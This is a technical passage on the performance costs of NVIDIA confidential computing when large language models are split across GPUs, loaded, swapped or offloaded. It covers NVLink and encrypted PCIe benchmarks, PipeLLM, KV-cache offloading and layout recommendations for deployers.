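Some models do not fit on any single GPU. Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights take about 397 GB at 8 bits per weight, needs at least three B200s. Most layouts divide a model among two, four or eight GPUs, so four is the practical minimum. Four B200s leave about 335 GB for the users' caches and working space.

GPUs that share a model have to exchange data for every token. They do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which runs through switch chips inside the server. Confidential mode slows these exchanges, and the size of the slowdown depends on how the deployer divides the model.

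### What the GPUs send one another

With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and calculates a partial result. Before any GPU can continue, they must add up their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce. This happens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the rest of the layer's arithmetic. The 70 GB example has 80 layers, so each decode step needs 160 all-reduces, each of 16 KB per conversation.

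Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models. Each GPU holds some of the model's sub-networks, called experts. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the GPUs send the numbers representing each token to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, which then send the results back. This exchange is called an all-to-all because every GPU may need to send data to every other GPU.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers. The 70 GB model, split over four GPUs, would send 16 KB per token across three boundaries and would need no all-reduces. But each token goes through all the layers in order, so a single user's answer comes no faster. The GPUs also stay busy only if several batches are in progress.

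With data parallelism, each GPU runs its own copy of the model for its own users. The copies exchange no data while serving, but in training they must combine their weight updates at every step. Servers for mixture-of-experts models often keep a full copy of the attention weights on each GPU, along with the caches for that GPU's users, but spread the experts over all the GPUs.

### What Hopper and Blackwell support

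In the ordinary confidential mode for Hopper GPUs, a virtual machine gets one GPU, and GPUs cannot exchange data directly. Chrapek and colleagues note that protected traffic between GPUs has to go through the host. They cite a limit of about 3 GB/s for GPUs in separate confidential virtual machines, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. With tensor parallelism, the all-reduces for one 8,192-token prompt on the 70 GB model involve about 21 GB of data, which would take at least seven seconds at 3 GB/s.

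NVIDIA's alternative for Hopper, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and their four switches to one confidential virtual machine. The attestation report covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Traffic between the GPUs and the processor stays encrypted, but NVLink traffic does not. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The host's software still has no access to the virtual machine or its GPUs, but somebody who managed to tap the NVLink wiring could read the intermediate results. SpliTEE showed that such data can reveal most of a prompt.

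The mode also has practical limits, which NVIDIA lists in its August 2025 release notes. It works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, and a customer cannot use only four of the GPUs. NCCL, NVIDIA's own library, is the only supported software for communication between GPUs. The mode cannot replace encryption keys while running, so operators have to restart the virtual machine from time to time.

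Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that puts up to eight of these GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but the release notes from the same month still allowed only one. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight B200s worked with version 590 of the driver. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers. A deployer with an older driver should upgrade before planning to split a model.

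On Blackwell in confidential mode, the switches pass on encrypted data that they cannot read. This is safer, but it rules out a shortcut called multicast, in which the switch adds up the GPUs' partial results. The GPUs have to do the additions instead and send more data. Some fast kernels also do not run without multicast, even if they barely use it, and NVIDIA has patched SGLang to keep one of them working.

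Verma and Drean write that Hopper keeps multicast because its switches are inside the trusted area, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too. Software that depends on them needs testing on the exact release it will run on.

### Bandwidth and delay on the link

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200s with protection off and on.

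| Test | Off | On | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Reads by the GPU's cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
| Writes by the GPU's cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
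| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The paper gives the loss for both collective operations as 10%, but the speeds it reports work out to losses of 15.7% and 12.8%. It also suggests that collective operations hide part of the encryption overhead by overlapping transfers. The recalculated losses are no smaller than those for the copy engines, so they give little support to that idea.

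Verma and Drean measured an 11% loss of bandwidth for large transfers on B300s and an extra 10 to 15 µs for each small exchange. Small exchanges also took an extra 9 to 13 µs on H200s, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so encryption cannot be the main cause of the delay. They suspect NVIDIA's closed-source GPU firmware.

Lower bandwidth matters most for large exchanges between GPUs, and the fixed delay for small ones. The next table estimates both effects for the 70 GB model under tensor parallelism. It uses the all-reduce speeds above and adds 10.8 µs per exchange, which is the increase for a small write.

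| Phase | Data per all-reduce | Added by lower bandwidth | Added by fixed delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One decode step, 16 conversations | 0.26 MB | 0.04 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Prefill of 8,192 tokens | 134 MB | 22 ms | 1.7 ms |

The two overheads are equal at about 11 MB per all-reduce, or roughly 650 tokens. Decode almost always stays below that size, and prefill of a long prompt goes well above it.

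An extra 1.7 ms per step would slow eight fast GPUs considerably, but well-tuned software seems to avoid most of it. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, on eight B200s with patched SGLang. A single conversation took about 5.8 ms per token, and they found no loss. A hundred exchanges with an extra 10.8 µs each would have added 19% to that time. Their version of SGLang uses its own all-reduce instead of NCCL's, which may explain the difference.

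The result was very different when Verma and Drean split another large model, Kimi K2.6, over eight B300s with unpatched vLLM. The time between tokens rose by 118% for a single request and by 49% with 32 requests and long prompts. The slower kernel submissions of a confidential group add to these figures.

### Why short answers lose more

Asad and Grunseid then varied the length of MiniMax's answers, using 1,024-token prompts and running 32 conversations at a time. The throughput loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The last column below, calculated from the throughputs, shows how much longer the server took to complete 32 requests in confidential mode.

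| Answer length | Tokens per second, off | Tokens per second, on | Throughput lost | Extra time for 32 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.8 s |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 1.0 s |
| 2,048, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.3 s |
| 2,048, median of five | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.9 s |
| 2,048, median of five, repeated | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 0.7 s |

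The extra time barely depends on the length of the answer, so most of it seems to be a fixed delay of about 25 ms per request. Longer answers spread this delay over more tokens. The single run with a 1.1% loss doesn't fit this pattern, and the repeated runs make 3% the better estimate for answers of 2,048 tokens.

A fixed delay per request would also explain most of the variation in loss as the load changed. With long answers, Asad and Grunseid measured no loss for up to eight conversations, 3.4% for 16, and 5.4% for both 64 and 128. At 25 ms per request, the loss would be about 1% with eight conversations, 5% with 64, and 7% with 128. These estimates fit the measurements reasonably well, given the noise in single runs.

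Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to the encrypted all-reduces during prefill, which also happens once per request. They argue that the small exchanges during decode barely matter because the GPU is already waiting for memory. But the slower link seems to add too little time to explain the loss. Even the 70 GB model, which uses far more weights per token than MiniMax, would lose only about 0.09 seconds on the all-reduces for 32 such prompts, compared with the 0.8 seconds measured. If the all-reduces were the cause, prompts four times as long should also have added about four times as much delay. But in another of their tests, with answers of 1,024 tokens, the extra time was 0.7 seconds for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 0.5 seconds for prompts of 4,096. Some other step in starting a request may be responsible, such as submitting the prefill kernels.

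### Four GPUs or eight

The loss for answers of 2,048 tokens was 1.5% on four B200s, about half the loss on eight. With the usual ring method, an all-reduce takes 14 successive transfers among eight GPUs and six among four, and each transfer has its own delay. Four GPUs also send less than half as much data in total.

This result comes from one set of five runs, and the advantage did not appear with short answers, where four GPUs lost 15%. Verma and Drean found a stronger version of the same pattern. This table shows the share of throughput that Kimi K2.6 lost on unpatched vLLM.

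| Requests at once | Split over four GPUs | Split over eight GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

The extra GPUs also barely increased MiniMax's speed. With 32 conversations in confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second and eight produced about 2,500. A deployer with eight GPUs could instead run two copies on four GPUs each, which together would serve 64 conversations at about 4,840 tokens per second. One copy on all eight produced 3,943 at that load.

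### Long prompts with and without tensor parallelism

Asad and Grunseid also tested longer prompts, with 32 conversations and 256-token answers. They ran MiniMax on four GPUs, with pairs of GPUs sharing the attention computation through tensor parallelism. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism, so each GPU handled attention for its own users.

| Prompt length | Lost with tensor parallelism | Extra time for 32 requests | Lost without | Extra time for 32 requests |
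| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4k | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8k | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16k | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs have to combine their attention results for every token of the prompt, so a longer prompt means more encrypted traffic and a larger delay. Without tensor parallelism, the delay did not grow with the prompt, so it made up a smaller share of the total processing time for longer prompts.

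The comparison is imperfect because the two runs used different models and different numbers of GPUs. Both also had overlap scheduling turned off. Asad and Grunseid found no loss when they served MiniMax with tensor parallelism on eight GPUs, using their recommended settings, prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048. Long prompts are therefore a reason to test a layout without tensor parallelism, but tensor parallelism does not always cause a loss with them.

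### Choosing a layout

These results suggest the following order of choices:

1. **If the model and its caches fit on one GPU, run a separate copy on each.** This suits the 70 GB model on B200s. Giving each GPU its own confidential virtual machine also avoids the slower kernel submissions of a confidential group.

2. **If they don't fit, use the smallest group that holds them.** Fill the remaining GPUs with further copies. On Hopper, one virtual machine has to take all eight GPUs, but it can run several copies of the model.

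3. **For a mixture-of-experts model, try spreading only the experts.** Each GPU then needs room for a full copy of the attention weights. This layout looks best for prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. At 4,000 tokens, it lost slightly more than tensor parallelism did.

4. **For a large dense model, start with tensor parallelism over the smallest group.** Pipeline parallelism is worth testing if total output matters more than each user's wait. Asad and Grunseid expect it to cost almost nothing in confidential mode, but they did not measure it.

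5. **Test with realistic answer lengths.** A service that classifies documents in a few words may lose far more than one that writes long reports.

Splitting a model across more GPUs can still be the right choice when one user needs the fastest possible answer. Using two Blackwell Ultra GPUs instead of one for the 70 GB model cuts the minimum time per token for a single conversation from 9.1 ms to about 4.5 ms, or to 6.3 ms if every all-reduce has the full extra delay. With that delay, the percentage overhead is much higher than on one GPU, but the user still gets each token sooner. Deployers should therefore compare layouts by their actual speed in confidential mode rather than by percentage overhead.

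Verma and Drean suggest planning capacity for about 14% overhead on Hopper and 25 to 30% on Blackwell when busy servers run unpatched software. Asad and Grunseid's patched server had much lower overhead.

### Training

GPUs also exchange data frequently during training, and they exchange far more of it than during decode. Asad and Grunseid timed training steps on eight B200s.

| Model and arithmetic | Step time, off | Step time, on | Increase | Throughput lost |
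| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 12% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 19% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 10% |

They attribute the increases entirely to encrypted communication. In their view, the 8-bit run slowed down more because faster arithmetic shortened the step while the amount of communication stayed the same. However, their 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one even without protection, so this explanation doesn't fit. The advice to use 16-bit arithmetic still holds for this set-up, where it was faster with and without protection.

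Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models, with one run per mode.

| Model | GPUs | Training all weights | Training with LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | 21.0% | 29.7% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This reduces the arithmetic, but the CPU still has to issue much the same sequence of operations to the GPUs, so the delays take up a larger share of the time for each step. The H200 results show that training can lose a lot of throughput even when NVLink is unencrypted.

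A job that takes ten days without protection would take about 12.7 days at a 21% loss and 14.2 days at 29.7%. Anyone renting the GPUs should budget for the extra days.

### Racks of 72 GPUs and bare-metal servers

NVIDIA also sells racks in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs, so a model too large for an eight-GPU server can run without sending data between servers over a slower connection. VentureBeat described the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in 2026, as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. The rack encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

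On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the previous generation of racks, Grace Blackwell NVL72, and to eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to Sina News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud is adding support on its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version of the rack. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential deployments, but they may not all rent out confidential racks yet.

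In the same announcement, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI company rent a whole server and run its own software on it without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA's product page says the AI company operates and verifies the environment itself, which keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted area. The AI company Cohere plans to use this option in its Model Vault service.

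A buyer has reason to ask how attestation works on the exact machine. On earlier systems, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP provided the processor's part of the attestation. A Grace Blackwell rack uses NVIDIA's own Grace processors instead, and NVIDIA's product page does not explain what replaces TDX or SEV-SNP.

The page gives no measurements to support its claim of "near-unencrypted performance" for the Vera Rubin rack. As of early December 2026, no independent measurements appear to exist for any confidential rack or for Confidential Bare Metal. Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and Yin and Wang all tested servers with at most eight GPUs. Their results cannot simply be scaled up, because kernel submissions were already slower in a group of eight than on one GPU, and nobody has published the figure for 72. Until someone does, a customer should ask for a trial on the rack, with protection off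 and on, before committing to a long contract.

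## Loading, swapping and offloading through the encrypted link

Splitting a model over several GPUs keeps all of it in HBM. A cheaper option is to leave part of the model, or some users' KV caches, in the CPU's memory and copy the data to the GPU when needed. This copying is slow on any machine, and confidential mode cuts the speed of the link to about a fifth of normal or less. GPU memory therefore limits models that don't fit in HBM, much as enclave memory limited models in early enclaves.

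Every model's weights have to cross the link once, when the server starts. For the 70 GB model, that takes about 7 seconds at one published speed and 20 at another, compared with 1.4 seconds without protection. The delay is negligible for a server that then runs for weeks, but serious for one that changes models every minute.

### Secure paging on a larger scale

These transfers resemble the secure paging of early SGX. Both encrypt the data every time it moves, use a tag to detect changes, and use a counter to detect old copies. Neither reuses an earlier encrypted copy, so both re-encrypt even weights that never change.

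SGX's secure paging moved 4 KB at a time and delivered roughly 0.33 GB/s, while the link to a confidential GPU can carry about 10 GB/s. The untrusted operating system chose which pages to evict under SGX, but on a confidential GPU the serving program or NVIDIA's driver chooses what to evict. The program and driver both run inside the confidential virtual machine, so the deployer can change the eviction policy.

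Relative to local memory, though, the encrypted link is slower than secure paging was. Secure paging was about 100 times slower than the ordinary memory of its day, while the link's 10 GB/s is 480 times slower than an H200's HBM. If just 1 GB of the example model's weights stayed in CPU memory, fetching it would take 100 ms per decode step. The H200 reads all 70 GB from HBM in 15 ms.

### One transfer through the bounce buffer

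A serving program copies data to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. CUDA splits the data into pieces, encrypts each piece on the CPU using the next message number, and puts it in the bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engine then fetches the piece, decrypts it using its own count of messages, and writes it to HBM.

The pieces averaged 517 KB in the decryption calls that Asad and Grunseid traced. At that size, the 70 GB model would cross the encrypted link in about 135,000 pieces.

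Without protection, the copy engine reads the program's memory directly and the processor only starts the transfer, but in confidential mode a processor core has to handle every byte.

### Why one core sets the ceiling

On Asad and Grunseid's server, a single core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. Copies of 64 MB reached 9.6 GB/s, and encryption used 77% of one core. Copies of 64 KB reached only 1.9 GB/s, because each copy has a fixed set-up time.

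Using more threads did not speed up copies to the GPU, which ran at 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads and at 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. According to the paper, this is because NVIDIA's current software runs each GPU's secure session on a single core. A model split across eight GPUs can load faster because it can use eight cores.

Yin and Wang got around this limit on an RTX PRO 6000 by using several CUDA contexts, which are separate working environments on the same GPU. One context carried about 5 GB/s, and 24 together carried about 35 GB/s. Adding more queues within one context changed nothing. Since Asad and Grunseid used only one context, the limit probably applies to each context rather than to the whole GPU. A deployer benefits only if the loading software uses several contexts.

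The two groups also disagree about whether encryption is the bottleneck. Yin and Wang turned off the processor's widest encryption instructions and lost only 3.4% of the speed, so they attribute the slowdown to the limited number of secure channels. But that test ran at about 40 GB/s in both directions combined, well above what they measured with one context, so it is weak evidence about what limits a single context. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that an H100's link could carry up to 40 GB/s when data was encrypted in advance, compared with less than 6 GB/s normally. That result supports the simpler explanation that a program with one context waits mostly for encryption.

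| Test, copying to the GPU | GPU | Protection off | Protection on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid, one GPU, 64 MB copies | B200 | Not given | 9.6 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, listed with four-GPU tests | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang, one context | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang, several processes, best result | B300 | 55.6 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang, one context | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
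| Tan and colleagues, 32 MB copies | H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s |

The two B200 figures differ by almost a factor of three, and the paper doesn't explain why. The lower one appears beside the NVLink results for four GPUs, without a copy size or number of threads. Different test programs may account for much of the gap. Yin and Wang measured more than 11 GB/s with one program and 5 GB/s with another on their RTX PRO 6000. Planning with both speeds is sensible until a deployer has timed the actual server.

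| What crosses the link | Size | At 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | At 10 GB/s | At 3.5 GB/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of the example model | 70 GB | 1.4 s | 7 s | 20 s |
| Cache for 8,192 tokens | 2.7 GB | 0.05 s | 0.27 s | 0.77 s |
| Cache for 32,768 tokens | 10.7 GB | 0.21 s | 1.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Cache for 131,072 tokens | 43 GB | 0.83 s | 4.3 s | 12 s |

### Loading software can be slower than the link

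Real loading times can be far longer than these, because the software also has to read the files, arrange the numbers and prepare each copy. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 63 GB of weights, onto a confidential B300 in several ways.

| Loading method | Time |
| --- | --- |
| vLLM's default | 287 s |
| The same file format with eight threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 s |
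| Eight CUDA contexts, kept open for reuse | 20 s |
| Eight contexts, opened before loading and closed afterwards | 8.4 s |

At the speed they measured for one context, the weights would cross the link in 5.6 seconds. The default loader took fifty times as long, so it must have spent most of that time on something other than the transfer. Their summary blames the encrypted link for the 34-fold slowdown between the fastest and slowest methods, but both runs used confidential mode. Without a time for the same load with confidential mode off, the share due to confidentiality is unknown.

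The best time excludes opening eight contexts, which took 5.2 seconds, and closing them, which took 3.9. It also comes from a warm run. Even so, changing the loader can save minutes, so it should come before any attempt to speed up the encryption.

Even a five-minute load is tolerable for a long-running server, but it is a bigger problem for a service that starts extra servers when demand rises or has to recover quickly from a crash.

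### Swapping models on one GPU

Some deployers share a GPU among several models and load each one as requests for it arrive. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested this on an 80 GB H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Only one model could be on the GPU at a time. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and every answer was 50 tokens long.

The researchers varied whether requests arrived irregularly, in bursts, or at a rate that rose to a peak and fell again. They also varied how long the server waited to collect a batch before running it. The time limits for answering a request were 40, 60 and 80 seconds, so the tests did not represent chatbot use.

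Confidential mode raised latency by 25 to 43%, and many more requests missed the tighter limits.

| Time limit | Answered in time, protection off | Answered in time, protection on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 s | 70% | 50% |
| 60 s | 85% | 70% |
| 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate with and without protection, so the researchers traced the 31 to 41% throughput loss to loading. The GPU spent less than half its time on inference even without protection.

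The experiment required swapping by design, but all three models would fit on the H100 at once. They take up 16, 17 and 27 GB, or 60 GB together, which leaves almost 20 GB for caches and working space. A deployer with a similar set of models could avoid the whole loss by keeping them loaded, though the batches would have to be smaller.

If the models don't all fit in memory at once, the server should run each one for longer before swapping. Suppose it serves a 70 GB model for a minute and then loads another of the same size. Loading takes up about 10% of its time at 10 GB/s and 25% at 3.5 GB/s. With ten minutes per model, those shares fall to about 1% and 3%, but users of the other models wait longer.

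### Encrypting the next transfer early

PipeLLM, Tan and colleagues' system, reduces the delay without changing the hardware or the serving program. It predicts which data the program will send to the GPU next and encrypts it while the GPU is busy with earlier work, so the encrypted data is ready when the request comes.

The prediction is fairly easy because serving programs move data in regular patterns. A program that keeps some layers in the processor's memory fetches them in the same order for every token. A program that moves out whole requests' caches usually brings back the most recently moved one first. PipeLLM identifies weights and caches by their size, since these transfers usually exceed 128 KB and most others are smaller than 8 KB.

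Message numbers make wrong guesses expensive. Each piece has to carry exactly the number that the GPU expects, so one unforeseen transfer could make everything encrypted after it useless. PipeLLM therefore leaves some room. Suppose that the next message number is 501, and that the program will soon need layers 3 and 4:

1. PipeLLM encrypts layer 3 with number 503 and layer 4 with 504, leaving two numbers free for small transfers.
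2. The program sends a user's new token, which takes number 501.
3. The program asks for layer 3. The GPU now expects number 502, so PipeLLM sends one meaningless byte with that number and then sends layer 3 with 503.
4. Layer 4 follows with number 504.

If the program had requested layer 4 before layer 3 in the same batch, PipeLLM could have held layer 4 back briefly and sent both in the order of their numbers. This is safe because the program waits for the whole batch before it starts calculating. But if four small transfers had come first, the count would have passed 503 and 504, and PipeLLM would have had to encrypt both layers again.

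The data might also change after PipeLLM has encrypted it, so PipeLLM makes the original memory read-only. An attempt to write there causes a fault, from which PipeLLM detects that the encrypted copy is out of date. Encrypted copies that are never sent stay in private memory, where the host cannot read them.

A simpler method would be to encrypt the weights once and send the same encrypted copy every time. Tan and colleagues reject this because the host could recognise repeated data, and a careless design would let the host replay old messages. They suggest that future GPUs could support this reuse safely.

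PipeLLM was tested on an H100 with Meta's OPT models. FlexGen, a program for running models too large for the GPU, kept part of the weights in the CPU's memory. vLLM kept all the weights in HBM but moved caches out of it when space ran short.

| What moved | Model | Performance lost, standard confidential mode | Performance lost, PipeLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, with FlexGen | OPT-66B, and OPT-175B at 4 bits | 82.8 to 88.2% | Under 19.6% |
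| Caches, with vLLM | OPT-30B | 33.3 to 52.8% | 5.2 to 14.2% |
| Caches, with vLLM | OPT-13B | Up to 23.6% | Under 8% |

The FlexGen losses are about what you would expect from the link speeds. A program limited entirely by the link should lose 89% of its throughput when the link slows from 55.3 to 5.8 GB/s. The vLLM figures are harder to interpret because the paper calls the 52.8% a latency overhead in one place and a loss of serving capability in another.

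In one vLLM test, PipeLLM's performance fell by only 8.3% even when it was forced to predict the wrong order every time. With two encryption threads, it also outperformed a version that used four threads without prediction. Moving weights took more threads because the encryption had to keep up with a much larger flow of data.

At 16 bits per weight, OPT-66B takes up 132 GB, so at least 52 GB has to cross the link for each pass through the model. That takes about a second even without encryption. PipeLLM brings a confidential server close to this unencrypted speed, which is already too slow for conversation but may suit overnight work.

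The vLLM tests are also dated. OPT-30B gives every attention head its own keys and values, so each token needs about 1.4 MB of cache, four times as much as in the 70 GB example. Newer models run out of space more slowly. *TokenCake* (2025), a paper on serving groups of AI agents, reports that the newer V1 version of vLLM dropped this form of swapping and recomputes lost caches instead.

PipeLLM also leaks a little information to the host, which can tell from the meaningless bytes when the server is swapping and how often the predictions fail. Tan and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could learn anything useful from this.

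### Should a server offload KV caches?

When a user pauses for a few minutes during a long conversation, the server can keep the cache in HBM, move it to the CPU's memory, or delete it and reprocess the whole conversation later.

Reprocessing an 8,192-token conversation takes about 1.1 quadrillion operations. NVIDIA's rated speed for the H200 assumes that half the weights are zeros, so an ordinary model can reach at most half that speed, and the calculation takes at least 0.6 seconds. Copying the cache back over an unprotected link takes 0.05 seconds, so offloading is clearly better there. In confidential mode, the same copy takes between 0.27 and 0.77 seconds, so offloading saves about half the time or none. The server also has to copy the cache out first.

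An AI agent stops generating whenever it uses a tool, such as a database, but these pauses are often too short to make offloading worthwhile. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling such agents, estimates that moving a 10.7 GB cache out and back takes 860 ms over an older, unprotected PCIe link. Typical file operations took 45 ms, database queries 120 ms and code execution 180 ms. Over an encrypted link running at 10 GB/s, the round trip would take more than two seconds.

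How the software schedules work can matter more than the speed of the link. Yin and Wang ran a 3-billion-weight model on a B300 while the caches of different conversations kept displacing one another from HBM. Confidential mode raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 ms. They say each request restored 1.1 GiB, which should take only about a tenth of a second at the measured link speed. Turning off overlap scheduling cut the wait to 413 ms, which suggests that the large copies had been competing with the scheduler's small ones.

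They also found that vLLM was writing gigabytes of cache to CPU memory and reading back only megabytes. They set it to save a block only after the block had appeared at least twice. On a confidential RTX PRO 6000, this cut the outgoing data from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 ms. This filter works well when many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, but helps less with private conversations that each user resumes once.

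### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Prefill needs computing power and decode needs memory bandwidth, so some operators run them on separate machines. The first machine processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the second, which generates the answer. On ordinary servers, GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write the GPU's memory directly.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. Data can leave a confidential GPU only in encrypted form, and the keys belong to the GPU and the confidential virtual machine. The network card is outside the trusted area and has no key, so the GPU can't give it readable data or accept data from it. The cache has to take a longer route:

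1. The first GPU encrypts the cache and places it in a bounce buffer. Its virtual machine decrypts it into private memory.
2. The virtual machine encrypts the cache again for the network and sends it to the second machine.
3. The second virtual machine decrypts it, encrypts it for its own GPU and places it in another bounce buffer.
4. The second GPU fetches the cache and decrypts it into HBM.

RDMA software also normally relies on pinned memory, and Asad and Grunseid note that this fast path is missing as well. They did not measure the overall slowdown.

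In the example model, the 2.7 GB cache for an 8,192-token prompt crosses an encrypted link twice, which takes roughly 0.54 seconds at 10 GB/s or 1.5 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, plus network time. A direct transfer through a 400-gigabit network card would take about 0.05 seconds.

The server can overlap part of this transfer with prefill by sending each layer's cache as soon as that layer is finished. An H200 that needs 0.6 seconds for such a prompt produces at most about 4.6 GB of cache per second. A 10 GB/s link could keep up with that, but a 3.5 GB/s link could not. A deployer should therefore start with prefill and decode on the same GPU, and separate them only if a test on the confidential machines shows a gain.

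### Giving the GPU direct access

The proposed remedy would let the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer. It combines two standards. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and admit it to the trusted area, and IDE encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware at both ends of the link. The processor's cores would no longer have to encrypt the data, and the extra copy into shared memory would be unnecessary.

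Asad and Grunseid expect that direct transfers between the network card and the GPU could work again inside the trusted area if the card also supported TDISP.

Every part of the path must support this method. Nertney and Mandakolathur list a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU, and matching firmware and drivers. Any PCIe switch between the processor and GPU must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through. They mention no Hopper GPU, so an upgrade may not be available for the H100 or H200.

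Support for direct access was not yet standard by mid-2026. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described direct access as an alternative in one passage and as a future option in another, while NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed only modes with bounce buffers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was still not shipping for a system like their B200 server. Yin and Wang also write that standard software does not yet include direct access.

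The speed is also uncertain. Tan and colleagues question whether the processors' encryption hardware can keep up in a typical server, which has two processors and eight GPUs. To match the unprotected speed of about 55 GB/s per GPU, each processor would have to encrypt about 220 GB/s for its four GPUs. A buyer offered this feature should ask for the exact list of supported parts and then time a large copy. A result near 10 GB/s, with one core busy encrypting, means the server is still using bounce buffers.

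### What to keep in HBM

1. Keep all the weights there. If they don't fit, try fewer bits per weight, a GPU with more memory or a second GPU before offloading any of them. This includes the rarely used experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

2. Keep the cache of every conversation that is generating an answer. Limit the number of simultaneous users so that new requests wait in a queue when HBM is full. A short queue is better than a server that moves caches in and out at every step.

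3. Keep idle caches for as long as there is room, starting with text that many requests share. When space runs out, compare the time to copy a cache back with the time to calculate it again on the actual server. If offloading wins, save only blocks that the server has already reused.

4. Keep several small models loaded if they fit together. If they don't, give the busiest model its own GPU and let the others take turns, with long periods between swaps.

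5. Leave enough free memory for the busiest hour. A server that fits its caches in HBM during a quiet test may start offloading under full load, so the test should include the longest conversations and the largest number of users that the service will accept.
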